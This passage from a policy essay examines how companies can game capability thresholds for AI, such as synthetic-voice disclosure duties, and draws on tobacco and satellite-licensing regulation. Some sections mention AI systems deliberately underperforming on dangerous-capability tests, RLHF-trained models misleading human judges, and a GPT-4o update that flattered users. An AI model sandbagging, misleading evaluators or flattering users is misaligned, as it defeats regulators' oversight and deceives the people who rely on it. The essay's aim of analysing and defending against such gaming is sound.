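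Companies can also influence a rule before it exists. Both investigations describe an internal Philip Morris document from 2007, which suggested that the company could itself propose a ban on "characterizing flavours", with menthol exempt. The document suggests that a major manufacturer thought it could accept a ban worded that way, though it doesn't prove that the company put the phrase into EU law seven years later.

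The wording also mattered for health. Tobacco Tactics describes a review by independent experts, who found strong evidence that menthol makes smoke easier to inhale even in amounts too small to produce a characterising flavour. A manufacturer could therefore obey the ban and keep some of the effect the ban was meant to remove. Similarly, callers could recognise a voice as synthetic but still trust it with their bank details.

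### Changing the product for the test

A company can also build a product that does badly only under test conditions. Suppose a voice has a faint metallic ring at high frequencies. Raters with good headphones hear the ring and call the voice artificial, so the duty to announce doesn't apply. But an ordinary telephone line removes most high frequencies, including the ring, so people who answer the phone think they are hearing a person. The regulator can prevent this by playing the voice to raters over a telephone line.

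A company that runs the model on its own computers can recognise the regulator's account and send it worse clips than other users get. AI systems may also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities, whether or not their developers encourage it.

### Choosing the samples and trying again

If the company supplies the clips, it can choose the least convincing ones for a danger threshold and the best ones for a quality threshold. It can do much the same by choosing the prompts. GPT-4.5 passed as human much less often with a plain prompt, so a company that wanted a low score could simply submit that prompt. In an uplift trial, the company could give novices too little time to learn how to use the system.

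A company that can't choose its samples may still be able to choose among its results. Take the panel of 15 listeners from the previous section, who decide by majority vote whether a voice sounds like a person. If 60% of the public would say that it does, the voice should have to announce itself, but a panel lets it off 21% of the time. If the company can hire three independent panels and show the regulator whichever result it likes, its chance of at least one pass is

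1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 0.51

With ten panels, the chance is about 91%. No panel has to be dishonest or even careless for this to work.

The obvious remedy is to allow one test only. But this is hard on a voice that 40% of the public would take for a person, which should be exempt and has a 21% chance of failing by bad luck. A better rule lets a company that fails ask for two more panels, and then counts all 45 votes together:

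| Rule on retests | Chance of exemption if 60% would take the voice for a person | If 40% would |
|---|---|---|
| One panel, no retest | 21% | 79% |
| Up to three panels, and any pass counts | 51% | 99% |
| After a failure, two more panels, and all 45 votes count | 25% | 95% |

Counting the votes from every test gives the exempt voice most of the benefit of a retest but gives the other voice very little. This works only if the regulator knows about every test, so the company has to register each one before starting it.

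Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, is an example of what happens without such limits. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers could test several private versions of a model at the same time, without having to release or identify them all. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

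A company can legitimately test many versions to find out which one people prefer, but the winner's score is partly due to luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage.

LMArena, which ran the website, replied that any developer could submit more versions, and that those who submitted fewer were not being treated unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. Neither point addresses the problem that the highest of several scores is partly luck. A simple correction is to discard the votes a company used to pick its version and rank that version on new ones. In response to a separate criticism, that some models appeared in far more votes than others, LMArena said it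 would change how it selected them.

LMArena tightened its policies in April 2025 after Meta advertised a second-place ranking for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned to human preferences and differed from the one it released. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version later ranked around 32nd.

### Winning over the raters

A company needs only a few allies on the panel to improve its chance of avoiding the duty. If three of the 15 listeners always vote that the voice is artificial, the duty applies only if at least eight of the other 12 take it for a person. For the voice that 60% of the public would take for a person, this raises the chance of avoiding the duty from 21% to 56%. The allies don't need to be told which voice is the company's if they can recognise it, as some experts could have recognised the AI models in GDPval by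 their writing habits.

Training can also make a product appeal to its raters, even if the company never contacts the panel. Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted approval. When people can't easily check an answer, this process rewards convincing answers as well as correct ones.

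In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes it better at misleading people. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether the model's computer programs, or its answers to questions about a long text, were correct. The model was never told to mislead anyone, but after the training it was better at convincing people and no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

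Suppose a model is right half the time, and a panel's reviewers accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 64% and changes nothing else, the approval rate rises to 77%. A regulator who looked only at approval would think the model had improved, when its wrong answers had only become harder to spot.

A less controlled example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. General users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who were a smaller panel, had noticed the problem and felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

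This kind of tuning matters most when raters judge usefulness, because they can misjudge it. By contrast, a voice that has learned to make callers take it for a person is convincing by definition. Under a danger threshold, however, a developer could train a voice to seem less human to the panel. It could reward whatever makes the regulator's usual raters say "artificial", such as an odd pause before names, even if callers who aren't listening for fakes would never notice.

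### Defences and what they cost

**Samples drawn by the regulator.** The best protection against hand-picked clips is for the regulator to generate the clips itself, using an ordinary customer account and prompts the company hasn't seen. The regulator has to pay for the account and for people who know how to get good results from the system. The skilled people are the larger expense, but they are needed because a regulator with clumsy prompts will underestimate the system even if the company does nothing to hide its capabilities.

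Requiring companies to register a single submission stops them from hiding failures and takes the regulator little work. The burden falls mainly on companies, which must commit to a version before they know how it will do. They can still experiment in private, but the official verdict has to come from new raters and new clips. The regulator should record a digital fingerprint of the tested model so that it can tell whether the company later changes it. It also needs a rule for small changes, or every security fix will require another panel.

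**Secret test items.** Publishing some prompts and hiding the rest, as Pasfield proposed, makes it harder to train for the test. But hidden prompts become less useful with reuse. A regulator that uses 100 prompts per test, retires them after five tests and runs ten tests a month needs 200 new prompts every month. A company can also read any prompts sent to a model on its own computers. The regulator must either use such prompts only once or run the model itself, which requires expensive hardware and enough security for the company to trust it with the model.

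The regulator should recruit and pay the raters itself, and hide the product names from them. The EU hired its tobacco assessors through a public tender, and the European Commission says that they work independently of the advisory panel. They were expensive to train. OCCRP reports that the 34 assessors each had 75 hours of training, or 2,550 hours in total, before they judged a product. Ordinary viewers need much less training, but a regulator that recruits them online has to check that they are real people and that nobody else is paying them.

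**Market surveillance.** A company can sell something different from what it submitted for testing, so inspectors have to buy the product once it is on sale and test it again. They can start with a cheap search. Brink, Glahn and Kjaer (2023) screened online tobacco shops and examined sample packs in Denmark for *Tobacco companies' exploitation of loopholes in the EU ban on menthol cigarettes*. Competitors can also supply evidence. Imperial and BAT both had JTI's cigarettes tested and sent the results to the British authorities. But BAT also threatened to launch a competing range if the authorities didn't act, and the authorities were asking about some of Imperial's own brands. Because rivals have their own interests, their evidence is a good reason to open a case but a poor basis for deciding it.

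Inspectors' time is the main expense, and many member states lack adequate resources for enforcement, according to the Commission's slides. A small inspectorate catches fewer violations, so it needs larger fines to deter them. If a company earns €2 million by swapping the model after the test, and inspectors catch one swap in five, the fine has to exceed €10 million to make swapping unprofitable on average.

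A regulator can combine a panel with a second kind of measure, as in the English cigarette test, because a trick that works on a panel may not work on an instrument, and vice versa. For a synthetic voice, the regulator could add a field trial. People would agree to receive research calls at some point in the next month, and researchers would ask them afterwards whether any caller had seemed artificial. If a firm had added an odd pause to the voice so that suspicious raters would notice it, the voice would probably pass for human much more often in the field trial than in the laboratory.

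The regulator has to decide beforehand what to do when the measures disagree. Suppose each of the two flags 80% of the voices that should be covered and wrongly flags 5% of those that shouldn't, and that their errors are independent. If one positive result triggers the duty, the regulator covers 96% of the voices it should and nearly 10% of those it shouldn't. If both results must be positive, the figures are 64% and 0.25%. As with a doubtful result from a single panel, one positive result could be enough to require a spoken announcement, while a ban should require both.

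## Keeping the threshold meaningful as capabilities rise

A panel's threshold can lose its meaning as AI systems improve, even if no company games the panel. Nearly every system may end up on the same side of the threshold. Raters may score the same system differently once they have better ones to compare it with. And a rule about how much a system helps people depends on what they would otherwise have used, which changes whenever a better model comes out.

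### When nearly every system passes

A test is saturated when almost all systems get the same result. Synthetic speech came close to this some years ago on the five-point opinion scale. In the recurring Blizzard Challenge, listeners rate competing teams' synthetic voices alongside recordings of the real speaker. *DelightfulTTS* (2021), Microsoft's account of its entry that year, reports that the company's voice was not significantly different from the real speaker in naturalness. *MuLanTTS* (2023) reports that Microsoft's 2023 voice averaged about 4.3, compared with 4.4 for the real recordings.

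Listeners in 2023 could still hear a difference, however, even though the voices' scores on the five-point scale were already near the maximum. In a MUSHRA test, where listeners could compare each voice with a real recording, the voice scored 0.75 out of 1 and the recording 0.94.

For some rules, saturation does little harm. If a rule requires any artificial voice that callers take for a person to be disclosed as artificial, and every voice on the market now qualifies, the rule still works as intended. The regulator is only wasting money on panels whose verdict it can predict. Saturation is more serious if the rule is supposed to identify the most capable systems for extra scrutiny. A ten-second test can't distinguish a voice that can fool callers for only ten seconds from one that can fool them for ten minutes.

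Some rules will also saturate sooner than others. People are already little better than chance at telling some cloned voices from real ones, but they still spot most of the fake faces from some image generators.

### Why the same voice scores lower every few years

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, had new listeners rate the best voice from each older technology in the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern systems. The old voices scored a point lower than in 2013. Their order stayed the same, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared.

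Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied the cause more systematically. They started with a single large test in which listeners had rated 187 systems from more than a decade of research, then ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. The lowest-rated of the 11 systems in the smallest test scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the full set, because listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear. The better systems' scores changed much less, and the largest rise was 0.15 points. Listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high grades more often than low ones.

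The narrower tests also distinguished more clearly between the best systems. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, 2 differed significantly in the full test and 25 in the smallest. A regulator could therefore deal with saturation by testing only good systems against one another, but this would make the scores even less comparable with earlier ones.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a verdict. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in results from 2022. They warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system. But a law that applied to voices scoring above 3.5 would have covered Tacotron 2 on the first two results and exempted it on the third.

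Replacing the raters might help with rater drift, but it doesn't help here because new raters would hear the same mix of voices. According to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, Le Maguer and colleagues ran further experiments and suggested relying on more robust tests such as MUSHRA until something better is available. However, Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier study in which MUSHRA scores also changed with the proportion of good and bad samples, even though the anchors stayed the same.

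### How small steps add up

Comparing a model only with the previous one can make it easy to miss a large gain. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 15 percentage points or more. Without AI, 20% of novices succeed.

| Tools available | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | – | – |
| First model | 32% | 12 points | 12 points |
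| Second model | 44% | 12 points | 24 points |
| Third model | 56% | 12 points | 36 points |

If the control group in each trial may use the previous model, no model ever reaches the 15-point limit, even though the success rate nearly triples overall. A limit on the ratio, such as a rule against doubling the success rate, would also fail because successive models multiply the rate by 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3. If every control group works without AI, the second model exceeds the 15-point limit.

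A regulator needs both the moving baseline, which measures what one release adds, and the frozen baseline, which measures the danger the public faces. A developer can reasonably object to the frozen baseline. If everyone can already use the second model, withholding the third prevents a gain of only 12 points, and the developer isn't responsible for the other 24. But if each developer is responsible only for its own step, no one is responsible for the total, which determines how many attacks succeed.

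It could also set limits, such as 15 points per step and 25 in total. These would exempt the first two models but not the third.

Current rules use different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its baseline at the tools available in 2021. The American state laws compare a model with other public sources, but not with earlier models of the same kind. A web page written with the help of such a model might still count as a public source.

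A frozen baseline makes the total gain easier to detect. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs about 290 people in each arm for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 56%, but only about 27 for a rise from 20% to 56%. However, a control group is hard to find. People may refuse to work without AI, as some of METR's developers did, and those who agree may have picked up skills from it over the years. The regulator could reuse the 20% from the original trial, but the new participants might differ from the old ones in other ways.

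### How the United States limited satellite images

American regulators have already dealt with a threshold that technology kept overtaking. They limited how sharp commercial satellite images could be, and relaxed the limits as foreign satellites improved.

Until 1972, intelligence analysts rated pictures only as poor, fair, good or very good, as Jack O'Connor, a former intelligence executive, recalled in SpaceNews in 2019. That year a joint team began work on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, partly because arms control negotiators needed to know what a picture could reveal. The scale rates a picture's usefulness from 0 to 9, and each level consists of tasks that an analyst can do with a picture of that quality. Resolution, roughly the size of the smallest visible detail, did not predict usefulness well enough by itself, according to *National imagery interpretability rating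 scales (NIIRS)* (1997). For example, a very sharp picture is useless if it shows only cloud.

The licences nevertheless set their limits in metres. The table places the main limits on the scale, using the tasks and resolution bands in FAS's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*.

| Date | Sharpest pictures allowed | Level | A task at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | About 10 m | 1 | Tell runways from taxiways at a large airfield |
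| April 1994 | 1 m | 5 | Tell whether a radar is on a vehicle or a trailer |
| December 2000 | 0.5 m | 6 | Identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck |
| June 2014 | 0.25 m | 7 | Identify individual railway sleepers |

(The match is approximate. The scale's bands refer to the smallest detail a viewer can make out, while satellite companies usually quote the distance on the ground between neighbouring pixels. That is a smaller number, so the pictures may belong about a level lower.)

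*Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson, 2012) gives the 10-metre limit as 33 feet. A French satellite matched it in 1986, and the Soviet Union was soon selling pictures with a resolution of about 20 feet. In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that set no fixed limit. According to *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (Vedda, 2017), the directive's drafters recognised that the technology would always be "a moving target". Officials would review each application separately and favour systems whose performance was available, or soon would be, on the world market.

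Individual licences still limited image resolution. Space Imaging received a one-metre licence in April 1994 and a half-metre licence on 6 December 2000, according to SpaceNews' *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World's Only*, which reproduces the company's announcement. By 2014 its successor, DigitalGlobe, could take satellite pictures at 0.41 metres but had to degrade them to 0.50 metres before selling them to ordinary customers, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*.

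DigitalGlobe had asked for a looser limit in May 2013, according to *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* (Clark, 2014). The company pointed to sharper satellites that foreign governments were planning. Such requests normally took 120 days, but this one took about a year. The best resolution of DigitalGlobe's main rival was still only 0.70 metres, so the government relaxed the limit before foreign companies had caught up.

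It was slower with radar satellites, which can take pictures at night and through cloud. In 2020 American companies could not sell radar pictures sharper than 0.5 metres, while foreign competitors were selling them at 0.24. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that replaced the old system, gives both figures. It was issued by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which also issues the licences.

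NOAA first proposed a fixed list of criteria to separate low-risk satellites from high-risk ones. Companies objected that the list was too rigid and would put almost every commercial system in the high-risk class. NOAA considered loosening the criteria, but it would then have had to update them repeatedly. It also noted that if it waited for foreign rivals to catch up before lifting each limit, American companies could at best be "tied for first place".

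The final rule took effect on 20 July 2020 and makes a satellite's obligations depend on who else can supply the same data:

- If a source that NOAA doesn't license, such as a foreign company, already offers substantially the same data, the licence contains only a minimum of conditions.
- If only other American licensees offer it, the company must also obey temporary government orders to stop taking or distributing certain pictures, for example in a crisis.
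- If nobody else offers it, the government can add further conditions for a year. It can extend them twice, by a year each time, and after that only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks.

The regulation *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020) defines two products as "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. Officials must consider factors beyond resolution, such as how often a satellite can photograph the same place. They can move a satellite into a less restricted class as foreign technology improves, but the regulation contains no matching procedure for moving it back if the foreign source disappears.

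The temporary conditions on remote sensing satellite licences give the government time to adapt, for instance by learning how to hide its activities from a new kind of sensor. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation said in Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions on Remote Sensing Sats* (2020) that much of the burden had moved from companies to the national security community. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the first set of conditions expired on 19 July 2023 and that NOAA removed 39 of them from licences, including all those then in force on a common type of radar.

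The interpretability scale has an advantage over opinion scores here. Whether an analyst can find the spare tyre in a picture doesn't depend on what other pictures are available, so better satellites don't lower old pictures' ratings. The tasks do become dated, though, because many refer to Soviet equipment that younger analysts may never have studied, and the agency responsible stopped certifying analysts on the scale in 2009, according to O'Connor.

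A regulator of synthetic voices could also define levels by task. A voice might reach level 1 if most callers take it for a person during a greeting, level 2 if they still do after a two-minute restaurant booking, and level 3 if they still do after a ten-minute argument about a bill. The higher levels will still distinguish between voices when all of them have reached level 1.

### Keeping old systems as a yardstick

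To keep the meaning of an opinion score stable, a regulator can archive some old systems and include them in every new test. Suppose the limit is 4.2, and two archived voices originally scored 4.0 and 4.5. In a new test they score 3.0 and 4.3. The old limit is two-fifths of the way between the original scores, so the equivalent limit in the new test is about 3.5. Adding one point to every new score would be wrong, because the weaker voice's score fell by a full point and the better voice's by only 0.2.

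Two archived voices are too few in practice. Among Cooper and Yamagishi's top 11 systems, scores in the full test and the smallest test correlated at only 0.42, so the regulator would need several archived voices near the limit. Alternatively, it could name one archived voice in the rule and ask raters directly whether a new voice sounds at least as natural. This avoids relying on numerical scores, but makes the result depend heavily on a single voice.

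The regulator also has to keep the systems running for years, and companies may not want to hand over working copies. With a frozen baseline for uplift, the regulator has to preserve the conditions of a trial instead of a product. Developers would object to both, since an old standard can impose duties for abilities that their customers now take for granted.

The public's reaction to an archived voice can change even though the recording stays the same. Suppose one archived voice fools 60% of callers in 2026 and 35% in 2031, because people have learned what to listen for. If the rule is meant to prevent deception, a new voice of the same quality should no longer count as exceeding a 50% limit. For such a rule, the regulator should rely on current callers and use the archive to find out whether a change in the results comes from the voices or the public.

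### Updating the reference on a schedule

The regulator could instead replace the reference every two years with a typical current product. The test would keep separating the best systems from ordinary ones, which is useful if the regulator can examine only a few systems closely. Companies would also know in advance when the standard would change.

But a rule like this allows the same accumulation as in the uplift example. A voice that stood out in 2026 would be ordinary by 2030, even if it deceived just as many people. Consumer groups would have good reason to object. The regulator can limit the damage by testing the old and new references together before each change and publishing how far the reference has moved in total since the rule began.

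The satellite rule is similar but has no timetable, since a foreign launch can change a company's obligations at any time. NOAA publishes dated benchmark sheets, such as *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023), which covered the second quarter of that year. The rule follows the market closely, but it lets foreign companies and governments decide how strict American regulation is.

### Reviews and expiry dates

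If nobody acts, a rule with a review clause stays in force, while one with an expiry clause lapses. California must review its definitions every year, but they remain until someone changes them. NOAA's temporary conditions end unless someone makes a case for keeping them. DigitalGlobe waited about a year for officials to relax a limit in 2014, whereas the 2023 conditions expired.

Expiry therefore suits a limit that is probably temporary and expensive to keep. But a useful protection can lapse because an agency is short of staff or a legislature is busy, and companies can delay a product until the date has passed. Security agencies and consumer groups would prefer a review, while companies would prefer an expiry date.

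The regulator has to review the threshold often enough to keep up with the technology. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months, so even an annual review could miss most of the rise. A regulator could also set a trigger for a special review, such as half the systems it tests exceeding the threshold.

### Making the test harder

A longer conversation, a direct comparison with real speech or a panel of audio engineers would distinguish between voices that an easy test can't. Microsoft's 2023 voice, for example, nearly tied with real speech on one test but fell well short on another. A harder test costs more per system, but it lets the regulator see which products are still improving.

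A harder test shouldn't replace the old one if the rule is about deception, because sharper raters would recognize, and so exempt, synthetic voices that still fool ordinary callers. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends testing speech for its intended use with its intended listeners. A regulator can therefore keep the original test for the original duty and use the harder one for an additional duty, such as monitoring for fraud.

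### Applying the duty to everyone

Once nearly every system exceeds a threshold, the regulator can abolish the test and apply the duty to all of them. Suppose 200 synthetic voices are on the market and 190 would have to announce themselves. Testing all of them at €5,000 each would cost €1 million. An exemption saves a company €20,000, so the tests would save the ten exempt companies only €200,000. It would therefore be cheaper to make every voice announce itself. The public would keep its protection, and companies would have no test to game.

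People with harmless uses would object. Someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a synthetic voice on the telephone shouldn't have to open every call with a warning, so the regulator would need exemptions based on use. The approach also depends on the duty being easy to comply with. Extending a ban to every system because most exceed a threshold would be much harder to justify.

### Should the threshold lapse?

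NOAA's main argument for dropping limits was that they no longer prevented the harm. If a foreign company sells the same picture of a military base, a restricted American company loses a customer and the base is just as exposed. NOAA added that strict rules had arguably driven some companies abroad and encouraged the foreign competition that made the rules ineffective. In 2001 the United States could keep Ikonos pictures of Afghanistan off the market by buying exclusive rights to them, because no other commercial satellite offered pictures that sharp. Vedda considered such a buyout impossible by 2017.

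Wide access also has benefits. Richelson describes private groups using commercial pictures to study North Korean prison camps and atrocities in Sudan. He also cites a government report that militants in Yemen used Google Earth to plan a failed 2006 attack on oil facilities, the kind of harm officials had feared.

The argument for letting a threshold lapse is weaker when each use does separate harm. One foreign picture may be enough to reveal a secret base, after which further pictures add little. But every deceptive telephone call can have a new victim. If honest companies announce their synthetic voices, their callers benefit even though criminals use other software and announce nothing. (There is a risk that callers will start to assume that any voice without an announcement belongs to a person.)

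If 56% of novices can complete a dangerous task using a model that anyone can download, restricting another model with the same success rate achieves little. A model that raises the rate to 70% still adds danger, so it would make more sense to raise the limit to the level of freely available models than to abolish it. It would also make sense to put more effort into controlling the materials that novices would need.

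"Available" also needs a strict definition. A system that costs thousands of euros and takes an expert to install is available in some sense, but a free phone app with the same ability would reach far more people. NOAA's requirement that a substitute be on the market is a sensible start, though for a dangerous ability the regulator should also ask whether the same people could already get it as easily elsewhere.

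Finally, the regulator should be careful about whose products it counts when deciding whether a threshold should lapse. If a threshold lapses once most companies exceed it, they can remove it by exceeding it together. NOAA avoided this by keeping its power to issue emergency orders when only American licensees offer a type of image, because an order to all of them would still work. An AI regulator could likewise let a threshold lapse only when the ability is available from systems it can't control, such as foreign services or models that anyone can download and run.
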